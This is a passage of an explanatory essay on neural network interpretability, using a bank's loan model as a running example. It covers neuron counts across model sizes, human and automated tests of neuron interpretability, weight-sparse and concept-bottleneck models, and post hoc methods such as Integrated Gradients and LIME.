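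Counting neurons supports the part of her view that concerns the stream. The Llama model that Arora and colleagues studied has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each. All 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Many neurons will have similar outputs, but if even one in fifty adds something distinct, the stream has to carry more than 9,000 different things in 4,096 dimensions. The stream would therefore still have superposition even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, and the superposition would increase with the number of distinct meanings.

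Vectors in the stream may be harder to interpret than the toy model and Shone and Dunlap's reading of neurons assume. Both treat a vector's direction as having one meaning and its length as showing how strongly that meaning applies. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered common language models towards four different tasks, depending only on how large a multiple of it he added. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but towards a third, unrelated task when added together. Labelling two contributions to the stream therefore does not always reveal what the model will do with their sum. These results don't show that ordinary neurons behave this way, because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects.

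## Whether networks become more opaque as they grow and improve

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a larger one that predicts repayment better. Premise 3 implies that the engineers will find the new network harder to explain, but whether they do may depend on what they measure.

### Four meanings of "more opaque"

Say the old network had 1,000 neurons. The engineers could describe what 600 of them detect, and about 300 mattered for a typical decision. The new network has 10,000 neurons, of which the engineers can describe 8,000, and about 1,000 matter for a typical decision. The new network also reads the letters that applicants attach, and nobody has worked out how it does this.

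The *number of parts* has risen tenfold, from 1,000 neurons to 10,000. The *share of parts nobody can describe* has fallen from 40% to 20%, although their number has risen from 400 to 2,000. The *number of parts involved in one decision* has risen from 300 to 1,000, although their share of the network has fallen from 30% to 10%. The *gap between what the network can do and what people have explained* has widened, because the network has gained an ability that nobody can explain. Engineers could therefore use these figures to argue that the new network is either more or less opaque than the old one.

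The number of parts is the easiest of these quantities to measure but the least informative. It grows with network size by definition, and it stays the same when engineers improve a network by training it for longer, so it can't be used to test whether accuracy makes networks opaque. Measuring the other three requires experiments.

### How many neurons a language model needs for one token

Goodfire's finding that a model could do without most of its activations came from a single model. In November 2026, inneratom-ai applied the same kind of test to 23 open language models ranging from 270 million to 35 billion weights. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token. inneratom-ai allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's test, and measured the share of MLP neurons each model had to keep for each token.

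In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Yet the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both results hold because

neurons needed = share × total neurons

The smallest model has about 37,000 MLP neurons, of which 37.9%, or 14,000, are needed. The largest has about 36 times as many, or 1.33 million, of which 21.5%, or 286,000, are needed. The number needed grew about 20-fold because the share fell by a factor of only 1.8. For the number to stay at 14,000, the share would have had to fall to about 1%.

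The number also rose in the other dense families. Because these families cover different size ranges, the last column gives the average rise per doubling in model size.

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
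| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

A Granite model with 2 billion weights needs more neurons per token than an OLMo model with 7 billion, so differences in the two families' design or training must matter as well as size.

The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is harder to interpret. The number was also higher in the larger of two Granite models of this type, but mostly because that model has more layers. The router sorts tokens, which can make neurons look more selective than they are, so anyone explaining a decision would have to explain the router's choice too.

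For dense models, the results support premise 3 if "more opaque" means that more parts contribute to each prediction. But the fixed 2.9% may exaggerate the trend. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount (0.058 for a loss of 2, compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3). The standard is therefore stricter for larger models, and some of the extra neurons may be what makes their predictions better.

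The test also covers everything a model computes for a token. At one neuron per second, reading a short description of each would take about four hours for the smallest Gemma model and more than three days for the largest. People usually want a narrower explanation. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for a model's choice between "have" and "has". A bank explaining why it refused an applicant needs only the neurons that made the difference between refusal and approval. If such circuits stay small as models grow, the count of 286,000 neurons matters much less to the applicant.

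### What people can tell about single units

Earlier experiments tested how well people could understand individual units in image-recognition networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The smallest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), had 6.8 million weights, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million.

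The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network. For each unit, an online worker saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

People were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the newest designs scored below GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it had no visible relation to how well people did when the examples were real photographs. When the examples were synthetic images, people did worse on the more accurate networks.

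The 80% score overstates how understandable all nine networks are, because the two new photographs were the most and least activating in the whole collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs. Scores dropped sharply, and people shown synthetic examples did little better than guessing. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly but not much about how it ordinarily behaves.

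Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a problem with comparing networks in this way. They reran the task for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, an older design, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image. Participants could still rule out a photograph that resembled the *weakly* activating examples, and this helped more with ResNet-50. In the original experiment ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, so the transformer did better relative to its own baseline. The similar scores in 2023 could therefore hide real differences between networks.

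Colin and colleagues designed a test that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants saw images that activated a feature, then either clicked where they thought it appeared in a new photograph or described it in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, not single neurons. The table shows the clicking scores for six vision transformers, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

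| Model | Size | Trained on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Small | Labelled photographs | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | Medium | Labelled photographs | 86.0 |
| CLIP | Medium | Images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Medium | Images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Medium | Images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Medium | Images alone | 71.0 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to particular tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, which is the same size, so their training probably explains the difference. The only comparison between sizes is ViT-S against the larger ViT-B, and ViT-B scored higher, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

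Colin and colleagues say the difference is not a trade-off with capability, because the interpretability scores had no significant correlation with performance on three visual tasks. But with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlations between ImageNet accuracy and their three measures of interpretability ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, so the more accurate models tended to be less interpretable, but this could easily be chance.

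Participants were also most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score. Confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether someone understands a feature, which is a reason to be cautious about estimates that rest on an expert's own judgement, such as Cammarata's 90%.

### Automatic descriptions of neurons

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, covering the largest Gemma 3 model would cost nearly $5 million. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore developed an automatic measure for vision networks that agrees well with human scores (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, 2024). According to Colin and colleagues, the networks in that study differed mainly in how many extremely uninterpretable units they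 had, which an average can hide.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had already automated the task for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

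OpenAI's announcement of the same name reports that just over 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the model being explained grew.

This is fairly direct evidence that a larger model has a larger share of neurons nobody can describe. But the scores depend on the explainer as well as the network. They rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and even GPT-4 did worse than people. They also depend on which units are explained. In one layer, neurons averaged 0.147, while directions that Bills and colleagues had optimised to be easy to explain averaged 0.718.

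A high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fired on all and only the text their explanations described, and whether the neurons had the effects the explanations implied. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations were far from faithful.

By 2026, Goodfire's descriptions of neurons in a model with 35 billion weights captured 73% of the neurons' measured effect, at least for strong activations. That model has more than 20 times as many weights as GPT-2 XL, so size alone had not made its neurons impossible to describe. However, the two cases also differed in model design, tools and test. A fairer test of premise 3 would apply one current method to models of several sizes from the same family.

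### Whether more accurate vision networks see as people do

Another group of studies examined whether more accurate networks use the same parts of a photograph as people. A person can probably follow a network's decision more easily if the network recognises a shovel by its blade than if it relies on a detail in the background.

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with human maps from ClickMe, a game in which players mark the parts of a photograph that matter most for recognising an object. They calculated how strongly every pixel affected each network's output, then correlated the resulting maps with the human ones, adjusting for how well people agreed with one another.

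DenseNet121 matched people best, at only 38%, and networks more accurate than DenseNet121 matched them less well. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network, at 85.8%, but its match with people was 22%, the same as that of a network with 63% accuracy. A second set of human maps showed a similar decline, as did an experiment in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden photograph contained an animal.

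But all of the matches were poor, including those at the start of the decline from 38% to 22%. Only half of the 84 networks did better than a single average of the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that networks got better at predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then got worse as it rose further. A second set of recordings showed the same reversal across hundreds of networks, 111 of which had human-level accuracy. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted the monkey neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

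Linsley and colleagues also tried to separate the possible causes. Among the less accurate networks, similarity to monkey neurons rose with accuracy and with the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, they could not explain the differences in similarity by any design choice they tested, including the number of weights, the number of layers, the training data and the type of architecture. These results are not evidence that size itself makes accurate networks less like animal vision.

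A network can also work differently from people and still be easy to understand. If it recognises a fish species from the watermark on a photo agency's pictures, an engineer can describe its rule in a sentence. Fel and colleagues suspect that some of the gains in accuracy come from such shortcuts in ImageNet.

Colin and colleagues tested the connection in their six models. The clicking scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with how closely the image regions a model uses match those that people use, but 0.84 with how closely the model's broad groupings of objects match human ones. Both figures are rough with so few models, but they suggest that the studies of image regions provide little evidence about whether people can understand a network's features.

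### Separating size, data, architecture and accuracy

In most of these comparisons, the networks differ in several ways. ConvNeXt-B is larger than GoogLeNet, has a newer design and is more accurate, so any of these could explain a difference in interpretability.

The results for *size* are mixed. Within a family of dense language models, a larger model needs more neurons per token but a smaller share of its neurons. ViT-B had more interpretable features than the smaller ViT-S. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that, among common vision networks, the smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower on automatic measures of interpretability. (Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across a whole image.) This also goes against premise 3, though size and accuracy varied together.

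Zimmermann and colleagues examined the effect of *data* by comparing two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and the other first trained on 400 million captioned images. The two versions had similar average interpretability scores. But in the version trained on more data, later layers were more interpretable than early ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the ImageNet version. Data may not be the only cause of this difference, because learning to match images with captions is also a different task.

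Some changes in architecture have made parts of a network much easier to understand. The forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes language models with a different activation function. A person could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of their MLP neurons, up from 35%, with no loss of performance. The change may have made some other features harder to find, so the models as a whole may not have become easier to understand. Newer architectural features also made the last layer of Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 much easier to read, without any change in size or data.

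To isolate *accuracy*, researchers have to improve a network while keeping its size and design fixed. Fel and colleagues did this by adding a second term to the loss:

L = L_task + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map)

The larger λ is, the more training favours the image regions that people use. Training a vision transformer this way raised its match with people from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by about 4%. A network can therefore become more accurate without using stranger parts of an image. But the loss here rewards more than prediction, so the result does not show how the regions a network uses change with accuracy when it is trained only to predict.

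Shai and colleagues ran a closer test on small transformers that learned from prediction alone. When the hidden processes interacted, further training made the transformers more accurate but partly undid the orderly arrangement they had formed. This supports premise 3 for accuracy, although the text was artificial and Shai and colleagues designed the interactions so that tracking the processes separately would reduce accuracy.

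### The gap between abilities and explanations

Researchers would need a list of a model's abilities, and a way to decide when an ability counts as explained, to measure the gap between what the model can do and what people have explained. They haven't agreed on either. Barez and colleagues expect the gap to widen, partly because larger models may develop forms of reasoning that nobody can yet trace.

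The gap between what models can do and what people can explain can also widen while research makes progress. If people explain 20 of a model's 100 abilities, and later 60 of its successor's 1,000, they have explained three times as many. But the explained share has fallen from 20% to 6%, and the number of unexplained abilities has risen from 80 to 940.

OpenAI hoped in 2023 that automation would keep networks from becoming more opaque as they grew, since more capable models should also write better explanations. Atkinson and Feucht report that, at the time, explanation scores improved only slowly as the explaining model grew and fell steeply as the explained model grew. Goodfire's results suggest that explainers have since become much better at describing single neurons, but they would still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce a single token.

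## What it costs to train a network to be interpretable

Explaining how so many neurons combine is hard partly because each one connects to thousands of others. Engineers can train a network to have far fewer connections and measure how much worse its predictions become. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small transformers that predict Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

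### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues used the ordinary prediction loss but restricted the weights. After each step of gradient descent, the training program kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron that would normally read thousands of numbers from the residual stream then reads only a handful. Spreading one concept across many neurons would use up many of the few connections available.

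They tested the models on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

For each task, a pruning program then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The program learned which nodes to keep by lowering

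task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

where k sets how strongly it favours small circuits. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information. The program fixed every other node at its average activation on ordinary code, so those nodes could not pass on anything about the example at hand. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 0.86. Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the number of nonzero weights connecting the nodes in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

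Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (which have nearly all weights nonzero) that had the same loss on ordinary code. When the researchers ablated only the circuit for a task, the model became much worse at that task.

### How the network closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, so there are two possible opening tokens, one with a double quotation mark and one with a single.

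In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both opening quote tokens, so it detects that a string has begun. Another is positive for the double quote and negative for the single quote, so it distinguishes them. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the position where the string should close, the head's query is always the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the value from there.

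Suppose the match scores 5 at the opening token and 0 at ten other tokens. Attention gives each token a share proportional to e raised to its score, so the opening token gets

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10) ≈ 0.94

If the recorded value is +1, the head adds about 0.94 to the final position, and the output weights turn this positive number into a double quotation mark. If the value is −1, the head adds about −0.94 and the model writes a single quotation mark.

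A reader can check every step of this explanation, but it covers only one task. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

The circuit for counting brackets allowed a stronger test, because it could be used to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. A long nested list should therefore produce an average similar to that of a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists on the whole, unpruned model, and it did close them with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket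 in a comment caused the opposite error in the sparse model, which then used too many closing brackets.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time.

### The price in prediction and in computing

Gao and colleagues varied the training to see how prediction and circuit size changed together.

- Keeping fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions.
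- Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits *and* better predictions. The wider model has more choice about where to put its connections, and fewer of them per neuron.
- Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

The trade-off from removing weights was measured within one architecture, as premise 2 requires. The other results support only part of premise 3, because improving prediction by training longer came with larger circuits, but improving it by widening the network did not. These are small models under an unusual restriction, so ordinary networks might behave differently.

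The extra width requires much more computing. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights can't use most of that speed. On the H100, a common AI chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the other circuits. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run.

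They expect better software to help but think such models will probably never match the most capable dense ones. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, whereas current open language models have billions of weights. A forum post from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the expense "a terrible cost" and treats having to train a new model as a drawback the researchers accept to get clean circuits.

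The sparse models might also help people study dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translated activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

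### Whether the small circuits are faithful

A small circuit can do a task differently from the whole model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with three tasks in simple English and mostly found smaller circuits in sparse models too. He then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a phrase about someone with a male name and "when" after one about someone with a female name. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

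The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have helped create it. Removing nodes changes what the remaining ones do. It also shrinks the activations, and the model's normalisation step then scales them back up, so a weak signal can determine the output. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

Another test compared pruned circuits with the full model on new cases. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, so they must have been using this shortcut.

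Drori's results are a reason for caution about pruning, but he says they do not count against sparse training itself. He also set the removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues used averages, and their bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the full model, which would be hard to explain if the circuit were only an artifact of pruning. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who had similar problems suggested ablating many different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes. A circuit that works only because the effects of particular removals cancel out would fail this test.

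### Whether single weights can be explained

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, without choosing tasks or circuits, and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

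To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only at "import" and "from" reduces that rise to 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, its recovery was at least 0.75, and restoring the weight everywhere the rule didn't apply recovered no more than 0.25. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights whose rules passed.

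| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable explanation from 1.5% to 9.6%. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had one.

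These figures may be too low, because the rules could refer only to nearby words. They could not easily express a condition such as "inside an open string", which is roughly what the string-closing circuit tracks. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

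### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

An older approach restricts how many neurons are active without restricting the weights. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit, the activation function that made more neurons easy to explain without hurting performance. It raises e to each neuron's total, divides each result by the sum of the results to get that neuron's share, and multiplies the neuron's total by its share. Three neurons with totals of 4, 1 and 1 have shares of about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, so their activations become 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. Strong neurons therefore suppress weak ones, which makes training less likely to spread a concept thinly across many neurons.

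*Sparse Transformer* (2026) goes further and lets only the few most active neurons in each MLP layer pass on a signal. It found that loss varies regularly with width and sparsity, and that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. Neurons in its main model scored 0.866 on an automated test of how well short descriptions fit them.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from a trained model and removes most of its attention connections while keeping its original loss. Fewer components then take part in each behaviour. The paper recommends against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

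*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes the ParityTransformer, which builds something like a sparse autoencoder into the network. Before each MLP layer, the model must rewrite the residual stream as a combination of a few directions from a much larger fixed set. Whatever this leaves out never reaches the MLP layer, so the features are ones the layer uses, which a sparse autoencoder trained afterwards can't guarantee.

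Storing a huge set of directions for every layer would take too much memory, so the program computes each direction when it needs it. It writes the feature's number in binary. The sign of each coordinate of the direction then depends on whether a particular selection of the digits contains an even or odd number of ones. In a stream with 2,048 dimensions, any two directions overlap by at most about 0.045, where 1 means they are identical.

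A ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion weights needed 20 billion tokens of training to reach about the same loss as a dense model trained on 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that training it took 8 to 14 times as much compute in total as training a comparable dense model. Its features were at least as good as a sparse autoencoder's for detecting concepts and better for steering the model. But most directions still represented two unrelated concepts, one when positive and one when negative, like the opposite pairs in the toy model of superposition. The researchers count each sign as a separate feature.

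It is hard to compare how much these methods sacrifice for interpretability because the projects tested interpretability differently. The methods that sacrifice less also explain less. The string-closing circuit shows every step from input to output, whereas a clear label for a neuron or feature doesn't explain the connections between features.

### Networks made of readable curves

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are designed to make each connection easier to read. Each connection applies a curve learned from the data to its input, rather than multiplying the input by a weight as in an ordinary network, and the neurons add up the results. With a single layer, this is an additive model like those that did well on tables of data.

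More layers allow inputs to interact. For example,

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

so a network can multiply x and y by first computing their sum and difference, then applying a squaring curve to each. *Singularity Formation* (2026) describes the general theorem behind the design. Any continuous function of several inputs on a bounded region can be built from functions of one input and addition. However, the functions may be so irregular that people long considered the theorem useless in practice. *Singularity Formation* is more hopeful, because most functions in science and daily life are smooth.

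Studies disagree on how much performance, if any, a network loses by being made interpretable. *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that a Kolmogorov-Arnold network learned to square numbers with about 80% less error than an ordinary network, using under 1% of the computation. But squaring a number requires only one curve, so the task strongly favours this design. On a small classification dataset the gap was much narrower, 98.4% accuracy against 96.3%. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) says that careful, fair comparisons of the two designs on physics equations often contradict each other. Even when a Kolmogorov-Arnold network stays accurate, it is far harder to understand with several layers containing thousands of curves than with a dozen curves.

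### Making predictions pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people chose and then uses them to predict the answer. A bank's network might estimate "secure job", "heavy debt" and "recent missed payments", and combine the three in a weighted sum. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the final outcomes, and adds a second term to the loss:

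L = L_task + λ × L_concept

Building concepts into a network requires extra parameters. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares small language models built around 623 concepts. The ordinary version has 4.21 million parameters, while the concept-based versions have between 4.92 and 9.78 million. Interpretable networks can also be less accurate. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), concept bottlenecks and weight-sparse transformers typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

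The strongest evidence against a large penalty comes from Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the developer Guide Labs. Unlike most language models, it learns by filling in masked tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. The model also learns about three times as many concepts of its own, which have no names. Its score for each possible token is an exact sum:

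score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The residual is whatever the concepts do not capture. Suppose the token "refused" gets 1.7 from named concepts, 0.8 from unnamed ones and 0.3 from the residual. Its score is the sum, 2.8, and the bank could list how much each named concept contributed to the 1.7.

To measure how concept-based training affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and concept-based versions of the same designs, using amounts of computing that varied about a thousandfold. For models that predict the next token, ten times as much computing cut the loss by about 15% with the concepts and 13% without. The concept models' disadvantage therefore did not grow over the range they tested, though this does not show that it disappears. They attribute the concept models' faster improvement partly to the smallest ones starting at a disadvantage. The concept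 layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B.

Steerling-8B's developers did not train an ordinary but otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model, so the effect of interpretability on performance at that size is unknown. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with an average of 57.8%, but they were trained on different data with 2 to 16 times as much computing, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with interpretability.

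Three things limit how much the sum explains. First, the concept layer in Steerling-8B accounts for about 88% of the score by the developers' measure, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. In the example above, the same measure would give 2.5/2.8, or 89%, although named concepts contribute only 61%. Second, the developers tried removing the residual, which would have sent every prediction through the concepts, but kept it because the model became noticeably less capable without it. Third, the concept layer comes after the transformer, so the bank could see that "missed payments" pushed the model towards "refused" but not how the transformer computed that the concept applied. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee does not cover every neuron or attention head.

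A concept's value can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest, which is known as *leakage*. If the exact value of "secure job" helps the network predict repayment, training may adjust that value to include information about age or neighbourhood, even though the label would still look right. Madsen and colleagues reduce this risk by sometimes replacing the model's concept values with the correct labels during training. Late in the first stage of training, as they relied less on the labels and masked more of the text, the named and unnamed concepts began to overlap. Later changes to the training partly reversed this.

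### When the interpretability score becomes the target

Leakage illustrates a general objection to training for interpretability. Any interpretability score measures something simpler than whether a person understands the network, such as the number of connections in a circuit or whether a concept matches its label. Once training rewards the score, gradient descent will raise it in whatever way reduces predictive accuracy least. The network may become clearer, or the computation that people cannot follow may move to a part that the score does not cover. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of clarity when the network was trained to achieve it.

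The same problem affects tools that explain a network after training. Drori's pruning program found small, accurate circuits that worked differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar failure in a tool that imitates a model's layers using sparse features. In a toy model whose workings were known, the tool replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers.

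This objection applies less to weight sparsity, because a connection with a weight of zero cannot carry any signal. But training can still make the remaining connections serve several functions, and Gao and colleagues found that some concepts were spread over groups of nodes that also had other functions.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* defends using interpretability tools to guide training, but agrees that crude versions fail. If engineers block the direction a network uses to represent a concept, and learning the concept would still help it fit the data, the network learns to represent it another way. Goodfire's principle is to influence what the network learns from each example rather than work against gradient descent. In one project, the company rewarded a model for producing fewer false statements, as judged by a detector that read the activations of a frozen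 copy. Training could not change the copy, and the detector still worked on the trained model afterwards.

Goodfire also suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This is a sensible precaution, but the company's evidence so far comes from fairly simple behaviours. Different tools can also miss the same things. If both sets detect only single directions in the residual stream, for instance, they will miss a concept that the network has learned to represent in another form.

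## Explaining single decisions after training

Developers rarely train networks to be interpretable, so a bank that wants to know why its network refused a loan usually needs a post hoc explanation. According to Premise 4, such an explanation does not remove the opacity. To test that premise, we need to look at what each method calculates, because some address a narrower question than why the network made its decision.

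### Gradients, local models and imitating rules

Gradient descent relies on calculating how the loss would change with each weight. The same calculus gives the change in the output with each input, ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a photograph, showing the size of each pixel's gradient as brightness produces a *saliency map*.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes in the input. Suppose a network predicts a default risk of 0.1, plus 0.3 for each of the first two missed payments. For an applicant with four missed payments, it predicts a risk of 0.7. The gradient for missed payments is zero because one more or one fewer would not change the prediction, even though missed payments raised it from 0.1 to 0.7.

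Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplying by the distance. With no missed payments as the baseline, the gradient is 0.3 for the first half of the path and zero for the second. The average is 0.15, and 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, which is the difference between 0.7 and 0.1. However, someone has to choose the baseline, and a different one gives a different answer.

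For altered copies z of the applicant's record, LIME picks the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the network and the weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original. If the copies have between three and five missed payments, the fitted line is flat and missed payments seem not to matter. If they have between zero and eight, it slopes upwards. Both lines fit correctly, so what the applicant hears depends on a setting that someone at the bank chose.

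Another approach imitates the whole network with rules. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, did this for small medical networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. Their program starts with random sets of if-then rules, keeps the best, and recombines and alters them over many generations. It scores each set by its fidelity:

fidelity = (cases where the rules and the network give the same answer) / (all cases tested)

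A second score favours sets with fewer conditions. The method does not need the original training data, because the program can feed the network random inputs and record its outputs. Kodavanti and colleagues report that this made the rules only slightly worse.

They also report that the rules were sometimes more accurate than the network, particularly for patients with extreme values. That is useful for diagnosis, but it means the rules and the network disagree about some patients, and for those patients the rules don't correctly explain the network's decisions.

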